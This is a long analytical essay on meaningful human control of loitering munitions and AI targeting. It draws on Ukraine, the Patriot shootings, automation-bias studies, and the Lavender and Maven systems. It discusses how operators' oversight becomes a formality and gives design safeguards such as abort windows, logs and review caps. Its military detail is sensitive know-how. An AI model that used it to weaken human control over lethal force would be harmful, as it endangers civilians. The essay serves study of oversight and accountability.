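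Early in the war in Ukraine, a pilot had to steer most small drones all the way, so they stopped when they lost their signal. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* describes Ukrainian operators watching helplessly as their drones drop. This dependence on a signal was a crude safeguard, and expensive for the army using the drones. Developers on both sides responded with machine vision. A pilot picks a target on the video feed, and the software locks on to its image so the drone can keep following it even if jamming cuts the link.

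Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that Ukrainian drones can fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres this way. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, that takes between 4 and 36 seconds. In half a minute, a crew could raise their hands or somebody could walk out of a house, and the pilot may no longer have a video feed to see it. The software might also lose track of a vehicle behind trees and pick up a similar one on the other side. A person has still chosen the target, so these drones mostly fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the pilot no longer has a practical way to fulfil the duty to cancel an attack that becomes unlawful.

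Armies have a strong reason to accept this. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit could then achieve with one or two drones what had taken eight or nine. Requiring every drone to break off when its link fails would give up most of that gain. However, the figures do not measure mistaken attacks. Ukrainian forces also expected these drones to land within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point, and that margin matters much more in a street than in a field.

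Designers could allow a short period of flight without a link. For example, the munition could finish an attack if it is within five seconds of impact when the signal stops, and otherwise turn away. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would travel about 140 metres in that time. A jammer with a much longer range would defeat nearly every attack, so an army at war would be tempted to lengthen the period until the rule had little effect.

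A cable preserves the link without this compromise. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* explains that fibre-optic drones are much harder to jam because they unroll a thin cable behind them instead of relying on radio. The cable limits their range, and War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, reports that countermeasures are already in development. Still, fibre is good evidence that an army can resist jamming and keep a person in control over short enough distances.

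The use of autonomy after a lost link has since spread. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that homes in on a target an operator has chosen, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. By August 2026, Ukraine was increasingly using drones that complete their mission after Russian jamming cuts their link, as 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reported. Ukrainian brigades also use the Bumblebee, a drone that can lock on to a target and strike it with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

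A few systems also leave the choice of target to software. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that his country tested drones with full authority to select and strike targets. Kyiv has not confirmed that test and officially says it does not field such systems, but according to Meduza, a former defence minister has spoken of trials in Crimea of AI that selects targets independently. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. The drones found there had no abort option and did not require a person to see the final target, whereas with a lock-on drone, a person sees the target before jamming removes the option to abort.

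### Self-destruct and self-deactivation

If no command can reach a munition, something on board has to end its mission. A self-destruct device blows it up, which leaves nothing dangerous on the ground but can injure people underneath. A self-deactivating munition becomes harmless when an essential part, usually the battery, runs out. This avoids an explosion but takes longer, and it leaves the explosive for someone to find. Boulanin and colleagues report that some existing weapons deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct when they meet a situation outside their programming. These safeguards help only if the software can recognize such a situation, and a munition misled by spoofed navigation signals cannot tell that it is in the wrong place.

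Explosive devices can also fail to go off. Some of the Russian AI drones in the Zaporizhzhia attacks did not detonate and stayed largely intact. A self-destruct command would not destroy a munition with a defective fuze.

For this reason, the CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines requires two mechanisms in mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a back-up that fails 1% of the time meets the second limit, since 10% × 1% = 0.1%. But if they share a battery or a circuit board, one fault can disable both, and the combined failure rate can be higher. The same standard would be a sensible starting point for a loitering munition, with the limits set in hours rather than days.

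### Logs and who can read them

A useful log would record the sensor readings, matches and commands needed for traceability, along with the score and threshold for each match, the munition's estimated position and how it was calculated, and the software version. The GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed in December 2025 that states must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may break the law, and investigators would have little evidence if the weapon kept no record.

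A munition that explodes will probably destroy its log. Engineers can protect the memory, as they do in aircraft, but a small munition has little weight to spare for this. The munition can also transmit the record as it flies, unless the signal is jammed. At a minimum, the launch unit can keep a copy of the target profile, boundary, timer and software that it loaded, which will survive the explosion and doesn't depend on a link to the munition in flight.

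Secrecy is another obstacle. The module from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that its object-recognition code was still readable, so Ukrainian experts could see what kinds of targets the drone had learned to attack. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts its own software so that Russia cannot copy it. An army that encrypts its software can still read its own logs, but outside investigators then depend on its cooperation. Readable code shows what a drone was able to attack, but investigators also need a record of the flight to determine why it exploded where it did.

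### What a clean test record proves

Engineers need to know how often each of these limits fails. Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial. The probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a clean run would have happened less than 5% of the time at a given failure rate, testers can reject that rate with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small *p*, a simple rule:

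highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that a weapon's failure rate is below 1%, because a weapon that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about once in twenty attempts. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

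| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | about 475 |
| 0.5% | 600 | about 950 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | about 4,750 |

These numbers are manageable for software that examines recorded images, but each full test of a self-destruct device uses up a munition. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would require destroying 3,000 munitions, so engineers test the parts separately and have to assume that they also work together.

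The rule requires independent trials, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Three hundred pictures of civilian trucks may come from only 30 trucks, each photographed ten times. If the software always gives the same answer for the same truck, the testers have run only 30 independent trials, and the highest plausible failure rate is 10% instead of 1%. Trials also lose their independence if testers correct the software after each failure and then repeat the same trials, because they have fitted the software to the test.

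The trials must also be representative, with the same mix of vehicles, weather, distances and backgrounds that the munition will meet. If 100 of 3,000 trials without a failure took place in snow, the failure rate in snow is only known to be probably below 3%, and a winter mission should rely on that figure. No sample can fully represent an enemy, who does not choose decoys at random and will build more of any that work.

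Even an excellent result can be less reassuring than it sounds, because a mission may give the munition many chances to fail. In the earlier calculation, a munition searching 30 square kilometres passed 60 civilian vehicles that resembled targets. If it misidentifies 0.1% of them, it has about a 6% chance of at least one false match in each mission. If it misidentifies 1%, the chance is about 45%.

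### Recognition outside the test conditions

Evidence from Ukraine suggests that target recognition gets much worse in poor conditions. CSIS found that advances in software had extended the distance at which drones recognise targets from 300 metres to as much as 2 kilometres in optimal conditions, but the average in combat was 1 kilometre. Sensors malfunctioned in harsh weather, and the software had difficulty tracking fast or camouflaged targets. But CSIS also found that AI could detect some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. A shorter recognition range does not necessarily mean more false matches, so range is only a rough guide to safety.

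Boulanin and colleagues concluded in 2020 that machines outperform people at recognising objects only in narrow circumstances, such as sorting pictures from an online database, and that an intelligent adversary could easily trick them. The best image software has improved enormously since then, but a cheap drone does not carry it. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images so that they run on inexpensive chips, and the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars. That drone's known failure was that it did not get round a building, which a test of its ability to recognise propane tanks would not have revealed.

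Developers freeze the model, so that it cannot learn in the field, to keep the test results and the legal review valid. The munition checks at start-up that nobody has altered its software, and investigators can later rerun the same version. But a frozen model becomes less reliable as the enemy repaints vehicles or the seasons change, and CSIS reports that recognition models need continuous updates from real-world data to stay accurate.

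Russia's Kronshtadt company has developed a system for this purpose called Mushtra-E. CSIS (2026) describes it as equipment that gathers new images, checks them, retrains the recognition software and loads it back on to drones. One version, for tactical units in the field, accepts only data from the user's own aircraft, which makes it harder for an enemy to feed it misleading images. How much AI software Kronshtadt's drones use in service has not been publicly confirmed, so Mushtra-E is better evidence that armies want such systems than that they have them.

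Retraining between flights is easier to control than learning during a flight, because someone can test the new version before it is used. Strictly, though, each new version starts with no clean trials. A unit that retrains every week could rerun 3,000 recorded trials overnight, but the recordings would come from the conditions that prompted the retraining. Each round would also need new footage, including footage of the civilian vehicles that the munition must not attack. A unit hunting for air-defence vehicles has little reason to collect footage of civilian ones.

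## Interfaces and the operator's real influence

When the recognition software is unsure about a vehicle, the munition can send the picture to an operator. This improves the result only if the operator sometimes corrects the software. An operator who lacks the information or time to do that can approve every attack and still have almost no effect on which attacks happen.

### What an interface has to show

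An interface consists of the screens, controls and software through which an operator watches and directs a weapon. In the UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) takes three requirements from research on human–robot teams: operators must be able to see what the system is doing, anticipate what it will do and influence it.

Puscas also uses the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Suppose a bus turns off the valley road while the invented loitering munition is diving on a radar vehicle. The operator has to notice the bus, realise that it is heading for the target and work out that it will arrive before the munition, but a sharp close-up of the radar vehicle would not help with any of these tasks.

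| What the operator needs to know | What the munition's screen could show |
|---|---|
| What the sensors detected | The target and its surroundings, the features that matched, and the age of the picture |
| How sure the software is | How often similar matches were wrong in tests, with a warning if conditions differ from the tests |
| What the munition will do next | Whether it will attack unless stopped, or wait for approval |
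| How long remains | A countdown to the last moment at which an abort command can work |

The countdown should end at the last moment the operator can abort the strike, not at impact. If the munition will hit in 20 seconds, needs 3 seconds to turn away and receives commands after a 1-second delay, the operator has 16 seconds to decide.

A system's confidence is harder to display. Puscas doubts that it helps much to tell an operator that a target is 87% likely to be lawful, because the operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% might be. The same figure may also seem different when shown as 13% uncertainty. But Puscas also cites studies in which people performed better when they had information about a system's uncertainty, including when they had to take over from it. Explanations can help an operator find a mistake, but they can also make a wrong answer more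 persuasive or take too long to read in combat.

The US directive requires readily understandable interfaces, but several experts warned Puscas that a simple display may only hide a system's complexity. Simplification works better when it removes a task that operators do not need to do. In studies of reconnaissance drones, for example, operators wanted to "fly the camera" and leave the aircraft's roll and pitch to the software.

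Even an excellent screen helps only if someone pays attention to it. Puscas describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a failure and be able to take over.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

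The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without alerting its crew. The Patriot battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

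The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, though Puscas says they had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders then tried to add a human check. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead.

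The check failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what the order would do in that mode. An on-screen warning that "ready" meant "fire" might have prevented the shooting. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

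Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training, which consisted largely of rote drills, did not cover this. The Army board called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises.

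The Army then added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training had not become much longer and that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. He also doubted that training could solve the problem of attention, and considered it unrealistic to expect constant vigilance in a job that a general had described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

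These were two accidents with many causes, so they cannot show how often operators trust a machine too much. They are better evidence that a person can have the power to stop an attack without knowing enough to use it.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Specialists disagree about which mistake led the American warship USS Vincennes to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988. Puscas blames a confusing display and a crew that trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer. Just teaching operators to distrust machines would therefore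 be a poor remedy.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on the subject, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to an AI tool might therefore lead operators to trust the tool too much, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

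In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. The cadets showed less automation bias and better-calibrated trust than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Military education may explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. It typically took 12 minutes and did not reproduce the fatigue, enemy attack or long run of targets that an operator may face.

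Other research suggests that motivation matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their own jobs, which is mildly reassuring about professional operators. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors from automation bias when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If an army improves its recognition software, its operators will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

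Sharing a task with a machine may also make people feel less responsible for it. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, proposes this diffusion of responsibility as one cause of automation bias.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for how much a person contributes to a system's actions. They use entropy, which measures the average uncertainty about a result in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that never varies has an entropy of zero. Their general formula is:

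Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, and H(Z) is the uncertainty about it. The Y terms are what the automation senses, how it analyses that information and which action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the Y terms are known. In the model, only the person can account for that remainder, so the fraction is the person's share of the uncertainty about Z.

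For a weapon that labels each object and leaves the decision to an operator, the formula simplifies to:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here Y is the machine's label and X is the operator's choice to attack or not.

In a hypothetical example, the munition's software labels 500 vehicles as air-defence vehicles and 500 as civilian. The operator sees a blurred copy of the same pictures and overrules only 5 labels in each group.

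- The operator attacks 495 + 5 = 500 of the 1,000 vehicles, so H(Z) = 1 bit.
- Once the label is known, the operator's choice is 99% predictable, so H(Z | Y) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.
- The operator's share is 0.08 / 1 = 8%.

This operator personally decided on all 500 attacks, yet the machine's labels account for 92% of the uncertainty about them. If the operator overrules the same proportion of labels in each group, the share changes as follows:

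| Labels the operator overrules | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

A high share does not mean good judgement, since an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. An operator who carefully checked every label and found them all correct would score zero, as would one who accepted every label without looking. The measure is also an average, so an operator who stops one attack in ten thousand has a tiny share, even if that attack would have hit a bus full of people. A low share is a reason to investigate whether an operator can catch errors, but it does not prove that the operator is useless.

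Douer and Meyer used their model to calculate how a rational operator would behave with machines of different quality. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from similar objects, the operator's share in determining the outcome fell below 20%. When it was more than three times as good, that share was close to zero. The results were the same whether the operator was in the loop or on it, but the model ignores time pressure, which often separates the two in practice.

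The operator's share of influence stays high if they have something to add, such as independent information. It also rises when the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes differently. An operator who cares far more than the designers did about sparing civilian trucks should overrule the software more often, even if the software has the better sensor.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. Douer and Meyer varied how accurate the students and the machine could be.

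| Student's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students overestimated their own ability and relied on the good machine far less than they should have. They did worse than if they had just followed the light, so more human influence made the results worse. This is a difficulty for anyone who treats influence as an aim in itself.

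People had a fairly accurate sense of how much they contributed. On a scale from 1 to 7, the less accurate students rated their own responsibility at 2.5 with the good machine and 4.3 with the poor one. Their opinion of the machine affected these ratings more than their actual contribution did. The students were sorting rectangles, which is very different from deciding whether to kill people, but the result suggests that operators may notice when their approval is a formality. An army that held such operators fully responsible would be blaming them for decisions they hardly influenced.

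The measure describes averages, but an inquiry usually concerns a single attack. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds two measures for single past events.

### Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, but the people who approve its recommendations can have as little influence as the operator with the blurred pictures.

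During the war in Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender, which held information on thousands of Palestinians. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) says intelligence staff reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds verifying some targets before authorising a strike, and quotes an interviewee who put Lavender's error rate at 10%. Responding to the original reports in 2024, the Israeli military said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

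Kahn and colleagues also think the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They believe Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision was setting the acceptable error rate, which reviewers further down the chain could do little to change.

The United States used AI on a larger scale against Iran in the war that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites US officials as saying that the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and recommends targets, helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven's capacity had risen from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. However,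 Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it was unclear how far the military relied on such tools.

According to AI Directory, Admiral Brad Cooper, a US commander in the war, said that a human makes the final decision on any strike. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long each review took, because many people may have worked at once and planners may have studied some targets before the war.

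On the first day, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab. It killed at least 157 people according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and at least 175 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Most were children. Klare cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". US Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role. By mid-July, the Pentagon had not issued an official statement, according to Opinio Juris.

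Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that it was military. According to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data.

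None of this establishes that AI chose the school. But if the account of outdated records is right, a careful reviewer could have approved the strike even without automation bias. Opinio Juris argues that asking only whether an AI system misidentified the school is too narrow, because such systems are part of a larger targeting process. That process determined whether the reviewers saw the analyst's note.

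### Giving operators something to contribute

A forced delay might have saved the Tornado, because new radar data would probably have corrected the classification. It would not have saved the school unless someone had used the time to look at newer pictures. Delay suits the munition better than missile defence, because a radar vehicle will often still be there after the munition has circled for another minute.

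Independent evidence is the most promising remedy, because it gives operators a reason to disagree when the machine is wrong. For the munition, this could be a picture from a separate drone or a recent report on civilian traffic. The source has to be separate, because a second screen that draws on the same outdated database would make the reviewer more confident without adding evidence about the target. Designers could also ask operators to record their own judgement before they see the software's answer, so that the answer cannot influence it.

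Training helps operators use the information an interface shows them. Hawley recommends training crews on difficult cases so they learn when to trust the system, and the West Point results are consistent with that advice. An army can test whether the training works by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many the operators catch. This would distinguish careful operators from those who approve everything, which Douer and Meyer's measure cannot do.

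A workload cap protects the time reviewers need for each target. Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 9,600 minutes in total. If each target needs ten minutes, they can review 960 a day. With 5,000 targets, they would have less than two minutes for each. Twenty is a realistic number of reviewers. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed twenty people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting unit of over two thousand. A cap would give up some of that gain, so commanders will be tempted to lift it in a major war, when reviewers are likely to be most overloaded.

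European civilian law already makes some of these remedies design requirements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

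The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so providers need to check the current timetable. The Act excludes systems made or used only for military purposes. An army could still write Article 14's requirements into a contract for the munition, but the article sets no figures for review time or the share of errors that operators must catch, so the army would have to add its own.

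## Where technical measures fall short

Suppose an army adds its own figures to the contract and gets everything it asks for. The munition has a boundary, a timer, a narrow target profile, an abort link and a log. Its operators have clear screens, pictures from a separate drone and enough time to study each target. There is still an argument that these features alone do not put the munition under meaningful human control:

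1. Meaningful human control requires people to foresee the weapon's effects, make the legal and moral judgement for the particular attack, be able to intervene, and answer for the result.
2. Technical measures constrain what the weapon does and inform the people who use it.
3. Constraint and information do not amount to judgement or to accountability.
4. Technical measures are therefore necessary for meaningful human control but not sufficient.

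The four demands fairly summarise the main accounts, though not everyone accepts all of them. Horowitz and Scharre approve of some weapons that nobody can recall, so they would not insist on the ability to intervene. The argument holds without that demand, because its conclusion depends on judgement and accountability. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command, reports a similar list by Boutin and Woodcock, in which people should understand how a system works in its surroundings, monitor its reliability, set explicit rules and mission limits, and judge whether the use of force is lawful. Engineers can support all of these tasks, but a person has to make the legal judgement.

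An abort link is a small exception to the idea that technical measures only constrain and inform, because it carries an operator's order to the weapon. The operator still decides when to send that order. Software that assessed the lawfulness of an attack by itself would be a more serious exception, and much of the disagreement is about whether such software could supply judgement.

Technical measures become necessary when a weapon keeps acting after people have made their last decision. A rifle needs no timer or boundary because the person aiming it controls it.

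### The bus and the radar

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to transport soldiers. If the soldiers get off at nine and schoolchildren get on at ten, the bus may be a military objective at nine but is not one by ten.

A narrower target profile does not help, because the bus has the same shape, heat and speed at both times, and a boundary does not help if the bus stays on the same road. A drone that followed the bus all morning could help a great deal by counting the people getting on and off. But an object can also be a military objective because of its purpose, meaning how the enemy intends to use it in the future. An empty bus driving towards a barracks may be about to collect soldiers, or the driver may live nearby. The ICRC considers the cues to such intentions too varied for a standard target profile. Under Additional Protocol I, an object normally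 used by civilians is presumed to be civilian in cases of doubt.

The same difficulty arises with people. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base during a war. A camera could record the same movements whether the thief wants to sell the weapons or is taking them to the enemy. The thief loses protection from attack only in the second case, and only for as long as the theft lasts.

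Designers can avoid the problem of the bus by leaving buses out of the target profile. This is a good technical measure, but it only enforces a decision people have already made never to let the weapon attack a kind of object whose status depends on its use.

Excluding buses from a weapon's targets does not solve the problem of proportionality, which arises even when the target is plainly military. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons that attack radars as part of a larger air attack on an enemy's air defences. The commander may assess the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, if that attack is a finite event with defined limits. If the strikes are not part of such an attack, the commander must assess the advantage of each one separately.

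Suppose the munition finds a radar vehicle beside a farmhouse where a family of four lives. The vehicle is one of five radars watching a route. If other munitions have already destroyed the others, destroying this one opens the route for a raid at dawn, and a commander might judge the risk to the family proportionate. If the others all still work, or headquarters has called off the raid, the same strike achieves very little. The munition's camera shows the same vehicle and farmhouse in every case.

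Engineers could fix part of this problem by sending the munition updates on the raid and the surviving radars. Even with these facts, something would still have to weigh a family's lives against the value of an open route. If a programmer stored acceptable levels of harm in a table, a person would have done the weighing, but for a whole class of attacks and without knowing about this farmhouse. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) adds that proportionality depends partly on what is morally at stake in winning a battle, which no sensor near the target can measure.

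Tests of AI models can also identify cases that need legal judgement without settling them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts, counting strikes on purely civilian targets and strikes on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military. Any strike on a purely civilian target suggests a breach of the principle of distinction. A high count of dual-use strikes does not show that a model broke the law, only that someone must carefully assess its choices for proportionality and precautions.

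Human judgement can also rule out attacks that the law permits. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2020) retells a story from Scharre's book *Army of None*. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not target her, although a machine programmed to attack lawful targets might have done so. A designer who had heard the story could program a weapon never to shoot children, but the soldiers held their fire without anyone having to anticipate the case.

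### What a commander has to know

Engineers can do more to support foresight than judgement. Devitt examines when a person is justified in relying on a weapon.

In the traditional account, people know something if they believe it, it is true and they have good grounds for it. Devitt imagines a soldier who sees the charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The soldier is right, but only by luck, because the charity also helps fighters. Similarly, if a commander launches the munition into an empty valley without reading the reconnaissance report, nobody gets hurt, but the commander did not foresee that.

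An enemy can make a data feed seem reliable when it is correct only by luck. In another of Devitt's cases, a tank crew relies on a feed that has always been accurate. The enemy has secretly taken it over and makes it report civilians in front of a building, where civilians happen to be. The crew would have believed the report even if the street had been empty, so their belief fails Nozick's test for knowledge. A later review that compared the feed with the facts would still mark the report as correct.

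How much a commander must understand about the software is more controversial. Devitt draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, and on this view they could also trust software whose individual decisions nobody can explain, if tests show it is reliable. The ICRC is much stricter and holds that using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing".

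The thermometer shows why some explanation is necessary. It is reliable in the shade but reads too high in direct sunlight, and someone with no knowledge of how it works may not realise this. Similarly, a commander does not have to follow every calculation in the recognition software, but does have to know which conditions make it fail. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) sets out a similar requirement that commanders know enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for deploying it.

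Even with a complete list of test conditions, the commander must still decide whether the current battlefield resembles them. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without the order. To know that they have such control, commanders must be confident that the real battlefield is similar to the one they have in mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this confidence should fall as the battlefield becomes more crowded and uncertain. A test certificate cannot restore it, because the testers have not seen the battlefield where the weapon will be used.

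Devitt's paper suggests that a drone could navigate on probabilities but should meet a stricter standard before using lethal force. In one example, a drone normally confirms a target through its own recognition software, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its own software left, it may have to withdraw. Engineers can program a rule that counts independent confirmations, and such a rule is one of the better ways to turn foresight into a design requirement.

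The paper's example of a reliable weapon is the Phalanx gun, which checks whether an object is approaching the ship, could manoeuvre to hit it and is flying within a certain range of speeds. Devitt considers automatic fire safe here because only weapons could meet these criteria. That may be too confident, given that the Patriot missile system's criteria matched a British Tornado jet.

### The responsibility gap

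Suppose a software update makes the munition mistake a fire engine for a missile carrier, and three firefighters die. The commander relied on the test results, the programmers ran every test the contract required, and the reviewers approved the software on the evidence they had. With a good log, investigators could find out which version was running and why it misidentified the fire engine, but perhaps there would be nobody they could fairly blame for the deaths.

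*Warfare* (2026) explains that this worries lawyers because a machine has no guilty mind, so the threat of punishment cannot encourage it to behave responsibly. One reply is that the person who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame. This works well for a commander who sent the weapon into a busy town, but not for one who had good reason to trust it and so lacked the intent or knowledge needed for a conviction.

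Compensation would not close the responsibility gap either. Some people propose that a state using an autonomous weapon should pay for all the civilian harm the weapon causes, regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation repairs damage, whereas criminal law condemns the people who did wrong. They quote the Nuremberg Tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

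Miller thinks armed forces can close much of the gap by designing people's jobs differently. He first separates three kinds of responsibility. A volcano or a robot can be causally responsible for a death, but only people can be morally responsible. Institutional responsibility comes with a role, such as commander or analyst, and an institution can create it on purpose.

Responsibility can also be joint. In Miller's example, a soldier sees a man digging and suspects that he is planting a bomb. A drone crew analyses close-up pictures and confirms the suspicion, the commander orders an attack, and the operator fires. Each person intentionally does their own part, believing correctly that together they will achieve an end they share. Each is therefore responsible for that part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Collective responsibility in this sense belongs to the individuals,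 not to an entity above them, so none of them can use it to deny their own responsibility.

The army can then attach duties to roles before anything goes wrong. For the munition, it could make one officer responsible for confirming that reviewers have approved the exact software version, and another for checking the age of the reconnaissance. If nobody made the check that would have caught the fire engine error, the officer assigned that check has failed in a duty and can face discipline or prosecution. Miller would also allow criminal liability for a whole unit if its members were jointly to blame, which could include people who failed to stop or report the others. Commanders would face heavier punishment than their subordinates.

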